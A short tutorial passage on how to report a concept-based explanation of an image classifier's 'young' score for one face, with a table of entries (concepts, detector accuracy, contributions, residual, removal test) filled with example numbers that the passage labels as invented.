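A short report can let readers judge an explanation without repeating the analysis. The example uses invented numbers for one face's "young" score. It measures contributions relative to the average face, so that features most faces lack don't dominate the list.

| Entry | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The network, the input, and the raw score | "Young" scores 2.4, and the average face scores 1.0 |
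| Concepts | The full list and where it came from | Grey hair, eyeglasses, beard and moustache, from CelebA's labels |
| Detector accuracy | Results on held-out images, including difficult negatives | Grey hair: 95% overall, 81% on faces with pale blond hair |
| Contributions | Each concept's amount, with its sign | Grey hair +0.7, eyeglasses +0.1, facial hair −0.2 |
| Residual | What the concepts leave unexplained | +0.8 of the 1.4 points above average |
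| Overlaps | Concepts that the detectors can't separate | Beard and moustache, reported together as "facial hair" |
| Removal result | The change in the network's score, the replacement value, and a random control | Moving grey hair to its average value lowers the score by 0.6, and random directions lower it by 0.1 |

In this example, the removal test supports the contribution from grey hair. But the residual is larger than any contribution, so most of the face's high score is still unexplained.
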